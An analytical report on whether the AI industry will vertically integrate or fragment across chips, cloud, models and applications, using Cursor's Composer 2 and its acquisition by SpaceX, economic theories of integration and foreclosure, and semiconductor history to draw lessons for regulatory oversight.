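# Will the AI Industry Integrate or Fragment? Forecasts of Its Structure and the Consequences for Oversight

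## The layers of the AI industry and the meaning of integration and fragmentation

AI products are made in stages. Some companies design and make chips, others run the data centres that house the chips, others train models on those machines, and others turn the models into products. Economists and regulators call these stages layers and the whole the AI stack. A company can work in one layer and trade with the rest, or it can own several. Nobody knows yet which arrangement will prevail. The outcome matters for supervision because it affects how many companies a regulator or safety auditor has to reach and how much each company knows about the finished product.

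Sources divide the AI industry into layers differently. NVIDIA (2026), the leading designer of AI processors, counts five in its annual report, with energy at the bottom. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, also counts five but includes data and leaves out energy. Four layers describe the industry well enough: chips, data centres and cloud, models, and applications. Energy then falls under data centres, and data under models.

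### One coding assistant, from chip to user

Cursor is an AI-assisted code editor for software developers. In March 2026 its maker, also called Cursor, released Composer 2, a model that plans and carries out programming tasks, and published a fairly detailed account of how it was trained. The account lets us follow one product through the whole stack.

The bottom layer of the AI industry is chips. NVIDIA designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, but it owns no chip factories. In its annual filing, NVIDIA names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as sellers of memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai for assembly, testing and packaging. So even this layer involves several companies. NVIDIA supplies the next layer with finished processors and systems, and with CUDA, the software platform that programmers use to run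 them.

Data centre and cloud companies install those processors in buildings with power, cooling and fast networks, and rent them out. They sell compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train and run models. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Cursor trained Composer 2 on NVIDIA's B300 chips, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a job that used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. A separate company, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that produced practice attempts during training, and received updated versions through S3, Amazon's cloud storage service.

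Cursor saved the most work at the model layer. Its researchers compared existing large models on internal tests and picked Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rather than training one from scratch. Kimi K2.5 is a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model on which developers build many products. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, about 1.04 trillion of them here) and run it. Cursor then trained it further in two phases. In the first, "continued pretraining", it trained the model on a large body of text that was mostly code. In the second, it used reinforcement learning, giving the model coding tasks inside a close copy of the Cursor editor and rewarding good solutions. A company that further trains or alters somebody else's model is called a downstream modifier. Cursor repeated the process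 for its next model, Composer 2.5, starting from the same Kimi parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

The extra training made a substantial difference on some kinds of work and little visible difference on others. On CursorBench, a test that Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, close to the 63.9 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That test probably overstates Composer 2's ability, because the model was trained in the same environment. On two public benchmarks the results were mixed. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5, but the gap on Terminal-Bench was wide, at 61.7 against 50.8.

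The last layer is the application, where the editor takes a developer's request, gives the model relevant files, lets it search, edit and run commands, and shows the developer the result. The editor also offers models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding assistants.

### Ownership across layers and competition within them

Vertical integration means that one company owns two or more layers of the stack. Specialization means that separate companies supply separate layers and trade with one another. Horizontal concentration means that a few companies hold most of a single layer, whatever else they own. People often confuse integration with concentration because both bring very large companies to mind, but either can occur without the other.

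NVIDIA is the clearest case. It makes its money by selling to other companies, and the OECD puts its share of the GPU market in 2023 at 90 percent, so it is both specialized and dominant. A supplier that many others depend on and cannot easily replace is a chokepoint. NVIDIA also releases its own models, so it is not confined to one layer. When it calls itself "vertically integrated, horizontally open," it uses "integrated" in a different sense, to mean that it designs chips, networking and software together. Coding assistants are nearly the opposite case. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the rivals that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, wanted to catch. All five both train models and sell an assistant, and they compete hard.

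| | A few companies hold most of the layer | Many companies compete in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialized** | AI chip design, where NVIDIA sells to most of the industry | Hosting of open-weight models, where Fireworks AI and others run models they did not train |
| **Vertically integrated** | The American telephone system before 1984, where AT&T made the equipment and ran most of the lines | Coding assistants, where at least five sellers also train their own models |

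One deal can integrate an industry both vertically and horizontally. On 14 August 2026 Cursor announced that it had become part of SpaceX, which had absorbed the model developer xAI in February. For Cursor this was vertical integration, since its new owner had the Grok foundation models and a very large stock of GPUs. For SpaceX it was at least partly horizontal. SpaceX already had a coding agent, Grok Build, and both companies trained models, so the deal also removed an independent competitor from the coding agent and model layers.

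### Why "integrated or not" is a matter of degree

SpaceX and Cursor were working almost as one company well before August. According to tbreak, a technology news site, SpaceX signed a $10 billion partnership with Cursor in April that included an option to buy it, and exercised the option on 16 June. The two trained Grok 4.5 together and it came out in July, while Cursor was still legally independent. Economists call this quasi-integration, in which a company ties a supplier or partner to itself through long contracts, loans or shares without owning it. A measure based only on ownership would have missed this relationship on 1 May and counted SpaceX and Cursor as unconnected companies.

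Cursor still bought models from outside companies after SpaceX acquired it. Two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and that it did not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. Within hours, Anthropic said it planned to add compute for its Claude models in Cursor, although it is both a competitor and a partner of SpaceX, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

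OpenAI let the November date pass and then changed its mind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, the same week that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family alongside SpaceX's Grok models. This is tapered integration, in which a company makes part of an input in-house and buys the rest. SpaceX negotiated to keep a rival's models in the editor even after buying it for $60 billion. But the agreement is only a few days old and its predecessor nearly ended over a change of owner, so it is weak evidence of a lasting pattern.

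SpaceX owns the data centres, the model and the application, but its integration does not extend to chips. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that training Grok 4.5 took tens of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, so SpaceX depends on the same chip designer as nearly everyone else.

### Three meanings of fragmentation

"Fragmentation" is the looser word, and writers on AI use it for at least three things. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, use it for specialization. They describe how organizations that once built machine learning systems from start to finish now buy in data, models and training, and they regard this shift as a sign of a maturing industry. Other people mean that a layer has many rivals, which is low horizontal concentration. The word can also refer to separate national industries. NVIDIA told investors that by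 the end of its fiscal year 2026 export controls had effectively shut it out of China's data centre market.

An industry can be fragmented in one of these senses and not in another. If it specialized until a different company dominated each layer, some people would call it extremely fragmented and others would say it was not fragmented at all. National separation is also less complete than the term suggests. For example, the same American editor that runs on American chips got its base model from Beijing-based Moonshot. The plain terms (specialization, many rivals, separate national industries) avoid most of this confusion. The OECD uses "regulatory fragmentation" for a different subject, the failure of public authorities to coordinate with each other.

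### What oversight has to reach

Oversight of AI includes regulation and third-party audits, in which a body outside a company examines its models or safety practices. In either case, the overseer must be able to get information from the companies that did the work and make them change something. Four kinds of work matter for oversight.

- **Training the model.** The trainer knows what went into the model and what early tests turned up. Particular attention goes to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.
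- **Altering it.** Further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so tests of the original may not describe the altered version.
- **Deploying it.** The company that puts a model in front of users decides which tools it can operate and sees how people use it.
- **Supplying compute.** Cloud companies know roughly how much computation a customer buys, and they can cut it off.

Some laws apply only above a training compute threshold, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This raises the question of whose computation counts when one company starts a model and another finishes it.

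For Composer 2, Moonshot did the training, Cursor altered and deployed the model, and Fireworks AI and cloud providers supplied the compute. For Grok 4.5 inside Grok Build, SpaceX is now responsible for nearly all of this work. But Grok Build also serves GPT-6 and Claude, so anyone who wants to examine the whole product has to deal with OpenAI and Anthropic as well. This tapered integration removes much of the simplification that SpaceX's ownership appears to offer a regulator.

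The difficulty with specialization is partly technical. Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI components do not fit together like building blocks. Once a company has trained a model further on new data, it is hard to tell which behaviour came from which contributor. Each company also tends to know its direct suppliers but little about the suppliers behind them, and an upstream developer can make changes that a downstream one cannot undo. In a theoretical and experimental case study, the same researchers found that explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the supply chain gets longer and wider. Applying this finding to safety audits is a guess, though a reasonable one.

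Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of this. Cursor did not name the base model at launch, and Moonshot confirmed that the model was its own only after outsiders reported the connection. Moonshot's statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), added that Cursor had access through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee then put the base model's share of the pretraining at about a quarter. If that is right, the "modifier" did most of the training, and a rule that covered only Moonshot would have missed it.

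Public documents reveal some of the relationships between AI organizations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses software to collect news articles, press releases and company blogs and extract these relationships from them. It classes an organization as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and downstream if it receives them. Many organizations are both, so the result looks more like a web than a chain. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering. Collection started from 36 model providers, so the dataset is densest around them, and it cannot include private deals.

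Integration removes some of these gaps, but it also removes outside suppliers that could correct a company's account of its model. Moonshot was a separate company with its own reasons to speak up about Composer 2. When one owner trains, alters and deploys a model, there is no such supplier.

### A version of the question that someone could check

The question "Will the AI industry integrate or fragment?" is too vague to score, because both sides could claim to be right on the same facts. A checkable version needs a date, a list of companies and two separate counts. The date could be 31 December 2028, and the list could be the ten companies whose best models rank highest on a public index that the forecaster names in advance.

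1. How many of the ten own at least three of the four layers?
2. In each layer, what is the smallest number of separately controlled companies that together make half of that year's sales worldwide?

Ownership here means more than half of the voting rights. A company owns the chip or data centre layer if its own designs or facilities meet at least half of its needs, which settles most cases of tapered integration. It owns the application layer if it sells a product to end users under its own name. Long contracts and minority stakes do not count, but the forecaster should list them separately so that quasi-integration is still recorded. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and others would work as long as nobody changes them afterwards. The threshold is three layers because most frontier developers already cover two, as OpenAI does by training models and running a chatbot.

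By these rules, SpaceX owns three layers today, all except chips. It also owned three before it bought Cursor for $60 billion, so the purchase doesn't change the first count. It could change only the second, by leaving one fewer company selling applications.

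## What economic theory predicts

Economists have asked since the 1930s why some companies make their own inputs while others buy them. Most of their answers depend on conditions such as how easily a buyer can switch suppliers or how large the market is. These conditions differ between layers of the AI industry, so the same theory can predict vertical integration in chips and specialization in applications.

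### Transaction costs and hold-up

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that companies organize so much work internally, even if markets direct resources well, because using a market costs money. Dourado's commentary of the same title lists the costs of finding out the relevant prices and negotiating contracts that cover every contingency. Managing work inside a company has costs too, so on Coase's account a company grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another company.

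Some AI transactions are very easy to arrange by this standard. An application company can buy a model's output at a published price per token (a fragment of text) and start the same day, which favours having separate companies specialize in models and applications. Renting a huge cluster of chips for several years is harder, because neither side knows how much compute the next model will need or what chips will cost by then. That uncertainty favours owning the data centre, or at least signing a long and complicated contract.

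Oliver Williamson turned Coase's idea into a theory of when buying goes wrong. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), reviews this work. The theory's central concept is asset specificity, or how much value an investment loses outside one particular relationship. Suppose a model developer could save $300 million in rent, compared with the next best supplier, by spending $200 million to rewrite its software for one cloud company's unusual chips. Once the developer has spent the money, the cloud company can raise the rent by almost $300 million before the developer would gain by leaving. Economists call this hold-up. A developer that expects it won't rewrite its software, although doing so would have created $100 million of value. Common ownership removes the problem, and a long contract with fixed prices reduces it.

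Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned in *Concentrating Intelligence* that it could use this leverage against OpenAI now that it was developing competing models. Microsoft, in turn, relied on OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the efficiency of building everything around one OpenAI model. A month later OpenAI nearly collapsed in a boardroom dispute, and Microsoft began to make models interchangeable in its products, as Ben Thompson recounts in *AI Integration and Modularization*, a 2024 article in his newsletter, Stratechery. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, including Amazon, which is giving it plenty of chips, according to an entry in *Modular versus Integrated*, Stratechery's index of Thompson's pieces on the subject.

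Hold-up pushes companies towards integration or quasi-integration where investments are specific, and hardly at all where they are not. NVIDIA's GPUs run almost anyone's models, so a developer who rents them can move to another provider. A model trained inside one particular editor, as Cursor's Composer 2 was, is worth much less elsewhere, so Cursor would be worse off if an outsider owned it.

### Two markups on one product

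Separate companies can also do worse than one owner when each has market power and adds its own markup, a problem economists call double marginalization. For example, suppose demand for an AI application is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Supplying the model costs 20 per unit, and the application company has no other costs.

A single integrated monopolist earns a profit of (P − 20) × Q, which is (80 − Q) × Q. This profit is largest at Q = 40, so the monopolist charges 60 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

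Suppose the company is split in two. The model company sets a wholesale price w, which is the application company's cost. By the same arithmetic, the application company sells (100 − w) / 2 units, so the model company earns (w − 20) × (100 − w) / 2, which is largest at w = 60. The application company then sells 20 units at 80. The model company earns 40 × 20 = 800 and the application company earns 20 × 20 = 400, for a total of 1,200. Customers pay more than they did before the split, and the two companies together earn less.

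Competition among application companies shrinks the effect and eventually eliminates it. The table adds cases in which several identical application companies buy from the same model company and each chooses how much to sell. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

| Arrangement | Final price | Units sold | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
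|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Model monopolist, one application company | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Model monopolist, two application companies | 73.3 | 26.7 | 1,422 | 356 |
| Model monopolist, five application companies | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,556 | 556 |
| Model monopolist, perfect competition in applications | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

In the last row, the application companies sell at cost, so only the model company's markup remains and a merger would add nothing. Competition among model companies has the same effect. If it drives the wholesale price down to 20, a single application company charges 60. A contract can also do this if the model company sells at 20 per unit and charges a fixed fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both companies at least as well off as before.

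The case for integrating to avoid a supplier's markup is weak between models and applications and strong for chips. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra described model companies whose prices barely covered their running costs, which leaves little markup to eliminate. They also cited an estimate that NVIDIA held 98 percent of the market for data centre GPUs. A company that buys many thousands of chips from a near-monopolist has good reason to want its own chips.

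The textbook calculation also holds the product's quality fixed, but AI companies can change it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one foundation model provider and two competing companies that pay to fine-tune its model, or train it further on their own data. Stronger price competition cuts the two companies' margins, so they spend less on fine-tuning and the product gets worse. Qian and colleagues find that policies promoting price competition help consumers only when compute or data preparation costs are high. Policies promoting quality competition always help consumers in their model, but they reduce the two companies' profits.

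Ownership also has a drawback that my example leaves out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a separate developer and deployer with a merged company. The merger removes the licence fee between them, so adapting the model is more profitable and the company does more of it. But the merged company has to use its own model, even when an entrant's would be cheaper to adapt. In a market where the best model changes every few months, this restriction could easily outweigh the saved fee, which is one reason to expect tapered integration, as in Grok Build.

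### Shutting out rivals

A company that owns two layers may practice foreclosure, which means using control of an input to weaken rivals who need it. The simplest form is refusing to sell. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) studies subtler forms, in which a model company sells access to application companies while running an application of its own. The model company could give rivals slower responses, shorter context limits (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or fewer features. An assistant that chooses among services could also steer users to its owner's.

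The provider gains customers by making rivals worse, but it loses their fees if they leave. In Besanson's model the provider gives rivals worse service when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the provider's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's. On the right, p is the fee each rival pays for access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, q is the quality of service it gets, and η measures how strongly rivals respond to bad service by staying out or moving elsewhere.

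Some made-up numbers help. With α = 0.6, m = 10, S = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the left side is 1.44. With p = 1, ρ = 0.8, q = 0.8 and η = 1, the right side is 1, so worse service pays. If rivals respond twice as strongly, the right side becomes 2 and it doesn't. (In the full model these quantities influence one another, so holding the others fixed is a simplification.)

OpenAI's notice to Cursor shows why η matters. Cursor could switch to Anthropic's models, and a supplier has little power over a customer with that alternative. But OpenAI said it gave notice because it distrusted the new owner, so the episode may have had little to do with foreclosure.

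Besanson also applies the economic model to four companies and finds conditions most favourable to foreclosure at Google and OpenAI. For Anthropic, the risk is low in consumer products and higher in coding, where Claude Code competes with rivals built on the same AI models. Many of the inputs are judgments, and Besanson presents the results as rough comparisons. I think the limits of the economic model itself matter more. It includes only one AI model provider, while three large ones compete for business customers, and it fits poorly where customers use software that routes requests among several AI models.

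In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Besanson treats tiered access as a separate mechanism, because competition among ordinary models does not erode the advantage of those who get the better one. Providers can have good safety reasons to restrict a model, but outsiders can't easily tell a safety restriction from a commercial one, and Besanson proposes that providers be required to disclose how they decide.

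The threat of foreclosure encourages integration on both sides. Model owners have a reason to enter applications, and application companies have a reason to secure a model before somebody cuts off their access.

### Whether the model layer tips to one company

Foreclosure is most dangerous when there are few model companies to choose from. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have made an argument about how many there will be, which they changed in a second version.

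In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, written when GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a "tendency towards natural monopoly" among the most capable models. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a frontier model is a large one-time cost, while each use costs little, so the company with the most users has the lowest average cost. One model can also serve many industries. Chips, data and experienced researchers are scarce, and early entrants already have them. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where these inputs are easier to get.

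By November 2024 that lead was gone. Sixteen labs had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The highest-ranked model would beat the fourth-ranked only about 58 percent of the time. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described "fierce competition" and wrote that economies of scale and scope *may* create a tendency towards concentration in the future.

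They still considered market tipping, however, and compared AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years until one or two survived and earned monopoly profits. Some of the forces behind tipping are weaker in AI, since one person's use of a chatbot does little to make it more useful to someone else. Others, including economies of scale and users' reluctance to switch, are just as strong. They also discussed an "intelligence feedback loop" particular to AI, in which a lab with better models uses them to build the next ones faster and pulls further ahead.

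Whether the market tips depends partly on whether the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI companies together earn $60 billion a year before development costs, and that keeping up costs each of them $10 billion. The market can support six companies. If earnings double and the cost triples, it can support four. If earnings triple and the cost only doubles, it can support nine. Real earnings and costs change just as quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite growth of about 3.1 times a year in spending on compute for frontier systems, and they say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

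Tipping would concentrate the market for models horizontally, but would not by itself cause vertical integration. A single model company could sell to thousands of independent application companies. Vipra and Korinek gave a reason in 2023 to expect something like this. A hospital or a manufacturer already has the records that make a model useful in its field, and a model company would have to buy or rebuild them. A regulator would then have one developer to examine and a very large number of companies altering or deploying its model.

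### Market growth and the cost of an in-house chip

The size of the market also affects integration. In 1951 the American economist George Stigler built on Adam Smith's remark that the size of the market limits the division of labour. In a small industry, no company can survive by doing only one specialized step, so each does every step itself. As the industry grows, a specialist can do one step for all the others, at a larger scale than any of them could reach alone. On this view, AI companies should become more specialized as the market expands. Fireworks AI, for example, runs other companies' models, a business that could hardly have existed when few people used such models.

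But a buyer can grow as well. A company that designs its own chip pays a fixed design cost and then saves something on each chip it would otherwise have bought, so

break-even number of chips = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose a company can buy a chip for $30,000, or spend $1 billion designing its own chip and software and then make each chip for $10,000. Its own chip saves $20,000 per unit, so the project breaks even at 50,000 chips.

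The result is sensitive to the chip's performance and the supplier's price. If the in-house chip does only half as much work, the company needs two of them, for a total of $20,000, to replace one bought chip. The saving falls to $10,000 and the break-even rises to 100,000 bought chips replaced. If the supplier also responds by cutting its price to $22,000, the saving falls to $2,000 and the break-even rises to 500,000. At $20,000 there is no saving, so the project never breaks even. The company also has to break even before the design goes out of date, and in 2024 Thompson described NVIDIA as moving to a new generation every year.

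Growth can therefore favor either specialization or integration, depending on whether it is spread across many buyers or concentrated in a few. A hundred medium-sized buyers support a specialist chip designer, but three giant ones may each pass the break-even point for designing their own chips and stop buying from it. Even a buyer that never leaves benefits from the threat of leaving, because it gives the supplier a reason to cut prices.

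### A simulation of computer makers

The computer industry has moved both toward and away from vertical integration. IBM bought components on the market at first, then made its own transistors and integrated circuits, and later bought microprocessors from Intel. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tried to explain these changes with a computer simulation in *Vertical Integration and Dis-integration of Computer Firms*. They considered transaction cost theory too static for this because it takes technology and companies' abilities as given. In their explanation, companies make components when they can do so about as well as specialists, and otherwise buy them.

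The researchers call the simulation "history-friendly". They turn a verbal explanation into a set of rules, run the rules and check whether the result matches the broad historical pattern, not actual sales or prices.

Their program covers 250 periods of three months each. Twelve computer makers start out buying components. Companies put their profits into research, which raises their chances of a better product, and buyers favour products that already sell well. Chips arrive in three generations: transistors at the start, integrated circuits in period 40 and microprocessors in period 120. Twelve new specialist chip makers enter with each generation.

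A computer maker is more likely to integrate if it is large compared with the biggest chip maker and if the chip technology is mature. For example, if it sells as many units as the biggest chip maker and the technology is at least five years old, it has a 50 percent chance of integrating each time it considers doing so. With four times the sales, the chance is 80 percent. An integrated company is more likely to go back to buying chips the further its own chip falls behind the best one on the market. While integrated, it gets a 10 percent bonus on its chip research because it can design the chip and computer together.

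Averaged over 100 runs, the program reproduces the history. One mainframe maker comes to dominate and integrates, and it continues to make its own chips when integrated circuits arrive. It stops when microprocessors arrive, because they are much better and are sold to many other industries. Personal computer makers rarely integrate.

Malerba and colleagues then changed one condition at a time.

- Without customers for chips outside the computer industry, the mainframe maker dropped its own chips only briefly and then integrated again. Personal computer makers often integrated too.
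- When mainframe buyers had less tendency to stick with the leading brand, no dominant company emerged and there was much less integration.
- Removing the same tendency among chip buyers made the chip industry less concentrated but hardly changed who integrated.
- When microprocessors were only a small improvement, the mainframe maker kept making its own chips.

These experiments show that the proposed mechanism can produce the pattern, and which parts of it are responsible. They can't show that it was the actual cause, because another set of rules might produce the same pattern. The researchers also chose the program's settings with the history in mind. For instance, they made the outside market for microprocessors about 130 times as large as the one for integrated circuits. They varied many other settings at random and got similar results, but held the four most important ones fixed in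 that check. The program also leaves out partial integration, which is common in AI, and the researchers don't claim to have a general theory.

The simulation suggests that integration in AI is more likely if most chips go to a handful of companies that could design their own, because the outside market is then small. A sudden large advance by a specialist chipmaker can reverse that integration. A company that makes its own chips can compare them directly with those on the market, but one that has stopped has to guess how good its own would be, and may find it hard to start again.

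### Integrated products first, modular ones later

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, explained some of the same history differently. In a passage that Thompson quotes, he argues that integrated companies win while products are not yet good enough for their customers, because engineers then need to adjust every part to every other part to get the most out of the technology. Standard connections between parts limit those adjustments. Early mainframes were built this way, and an independent maker of memory or operating systems could not have existed, because the designers of each part depended on the details of the others.

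Once products are more than good enough, buyers stop paying for extra performance and start to care about price, convenience and choice. Specialists who make interchangeable parts then take over. For AI, this predicts integration now and specialization later, with the switch coming earlier for easy tasks than for hard ones. AI probably became good enough at summarizing emails some time ago, but it is not yet good enough to run a long programming project without supervision.

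Cursor's experience fits the argument for integration. When Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further, the model improved far more on Cursor's internal test than on one of the public tests, so much of the gain probably came from fitting the model to the product. But Cursor started with an interchangeable part, an open-weight model, so its success is also evidence for modularity.

### Thompson's forecast and later events

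Thompson had long disagreed with Christensen about consumers. Christensen expected modular phones to overtake Apple's, but they didn't. Thompson argues that business buyers look at measurable costs, while consumers will pay for a product whose parts work well together. On this account, integration lasts in consumer markets, particularly when the benefit shows up in a device people hold, and modular products do better in business markets.

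In 2024 he applied this to AI, with reservations. Google was the most integrated company, with its own chips, data centres, models and applications. But its AI products were internet services rather than devices, and earlier internet companies had done well on ordinary hardware. He thought business customers would tend to use AI on whichever cloud already held their data. He expected models to become commodities and the largest gains to go to companies that operated in one layer and served everyone, though he said it was "up to Google to prove me wrong".

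By March 2026 Thompson had changed his mind about the business market. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) he argues that the important product is now the agent, which carries out a task and checks its own work. An agent needs a model and a harness, the software that directs the model and gives it tools. Anthropic's Claude Code became much more useful in December 2025, which Thompson attributes to the fit between its model and harness. His main evidence from the business market is Microsoft, which had wanted the models in its products to be interchangeable. That is not true of its Copilot Cowork agent, which is essentially a business version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Microsoft launched the agent alongside a new bundle at $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top tier.

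In the consumer market, at least one prominent company has taken a modular approach instead. Apple, the standard example of an integrated company, licenses Google's Gemini for its assistant and builds only the harness. The analyst Horace Dediu, whom Thompson quotes, puts the price at about $1 billion a year and calls the decision brilliant. Thompson doubts that Apple can make a good agent this way, though he concedes that consumers may not care. He also notes that Apple tried to build its own models and failed to ship them. Apple's choice is therefore poor evidence that consumers prefer modular AI, and it better fits the simulation's rule that a company buys what it can't make well enough.

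Neither half of the 2024 forecast has proved entirely right, and the revised version has problems too. Microsoft buys a closely fitted model and harness from Anthropic, which it does not own. This is specialization in ownership, even though the technology is tightly integrated. Grok Build also still runs rivals' models in SpaceX's harness. If an agent needed a model and harness from the same company, SpaceX would have had little reason to negotiate for OpenAI's models. I think the evidence supports the weaker claim that a company making both has an advantage, at least in programming, but customers still want a choice of models.

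### What theory leaves undecided

Most of these arguments are about coordination, which does not require a merger. A fixed fee can remove a double markup, and a long contract can limit hold-up. Economists can therefore predict where companies will want close ties with more confidence than whether those ties will take the form of ownership. Ownership matters to regulators because a merged company holds the records and is answerable for them, while two companies linked by a contract each hold part of the records and can blame each other.

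There is also no agreed measure of "good enough". Some customers are satisfied with today's models while others want much better ones, so Christensen's argument could imply an industry that is integrated at the frontier and modular behind it. Integrated companies would then earn most of the revenue, even though most companies would be specialized.

The conditions these theories depend on also change at different speeds. A new model can change which company has the best product within weeks, but designing a chip or building a data centre takes years. A company that integrates because of a gap between products may still own the chips or data centres long after the gap has closed. None of the theories predicts how long companies will keep such assets before selling them, which affects how often an overseer would have to recheck who owns what.

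## The case of semiconductors

In the 1970s a company that wanted to sell a chip of its own design had to own a factory to make it. By 2024 companies without factories accounted for half of integrated circuit sales. *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2020) quotes two management scholars who recall that around 1980 many observers thought the industry would consolidate into a few vertically integrated suppliers. Instead it specialized, and single companies came to dominate some of the new layers. Governments later used those companies to control who could get advanced chips.

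### From making everything to making one thing

The chip industry began with integrated companies and gradually split into specialized ones. According to Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, in *Semiconductors*, AT&T and IBM at first designed their own components, built most of the equipment for making them, and used the finished parts in their own systems. Merchant manufacturers, which made chips to sell to others, entered in the late 1950s, and specialized equipment makers followed in the early 1960s. Design and manufacture separated last, after 1980.

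AT&T made the first of these steps easier by sharing the transistor, which its Bell Laboratories had invented. It could have kept the patents to itself, but Langlois and Steinmueller, in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, describe how it licensed them widely and invited other companies to visit and learn. AT&T was betting that its telephone business would gain more from other people's improvements than it lost by giving up exclusive sales. Its staff also left to start or join rivals. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, founded a company in California, and in 1957 eight of his employees left to set up Fairchild's semiconductor division.

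The industry now has several kinds of specialist. Fabless companies, such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm, design and sell chips but own no fabrication plants (fabs). Foundries, such as TSMC, make chips to other companies' designs. Cadence and Synopsys sell chip design software, and equipment makers, such as the Dutch company ASML, sell machines to the fabs. Integrated device manufacturers, such as Intel and the memory makers, still both design and make chips.

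### A design that any factory could read

Every chip factory has design rules, which set the minimum width and spacing of the wires it can print reliably. In the 1970s each manufacturer kept its rules secret, so outsiders couldn't design chips. Carver Mead, a Caltech professor who wanted to teach chip design, later recalled that the rules were much the same.

Mead and Lynn Conway, a scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote simpler rules and published them in a textbook. Their rules gave sizes as multiples of a unit instead of as fixed measurements. If the minimum width of a wire is three units, a wire drawn at that width comes out 6 micrometres wide in a factory where the unit is 2 micrometres, and 3 micrometres wide in a later factory where the unit is 1 micrometre, without the designer having to redraw anything.

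They also needed a file format. Calma, which owned the leading one, refused to share it with Caltech, so researchers there wrote their own open format. It was very simple, and Kuan and West estimate from its page count that it was less than a third as complex as Rich Text Format, an old word-processing format. To cut the cost of small orders, Mead and Conway's group put many students' designs on one silicon wafer. In the autumn of 1979, Conway collected 124 designs from 11 universities and returned finished chips to the designers in 29 days.

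DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then paid for a permanent service called MOSIS. From 1981 it took designs over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and placed them with manufacturers that had spare capacity. Designers could have chips made without knowing much about the factory or telling the manufacturer what the chips were for.

Kuan and West give the government much of the credit. DARPA wanted military chips that more than one supplier could make, while the integrated companies had little reason to share their design rules with newcomers. But this is a single case, and DARPA did not consistently favor specialization. It also helped found SEMATECH, a consortium of large integrated chip makers, and was its biggest funder for years. The open format lost importance fairly quickly, since MOSIS was also accepting the commercial formats by 1988. Its main effect was to prove that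 one organization could design a chip and another could make it.

### What a factory costs

A 1983 census in the trade magazine *VLSI Design* found many new chip companies, all of which still had factories. The cost of those factories was rising fast. *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry*, from the American think tank ICLE, cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years, or grows 32-fold in twenty. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) estimates that keeping up the old pace of doubling the transistors on a chip takes eighteen times the resources it took in 1970.

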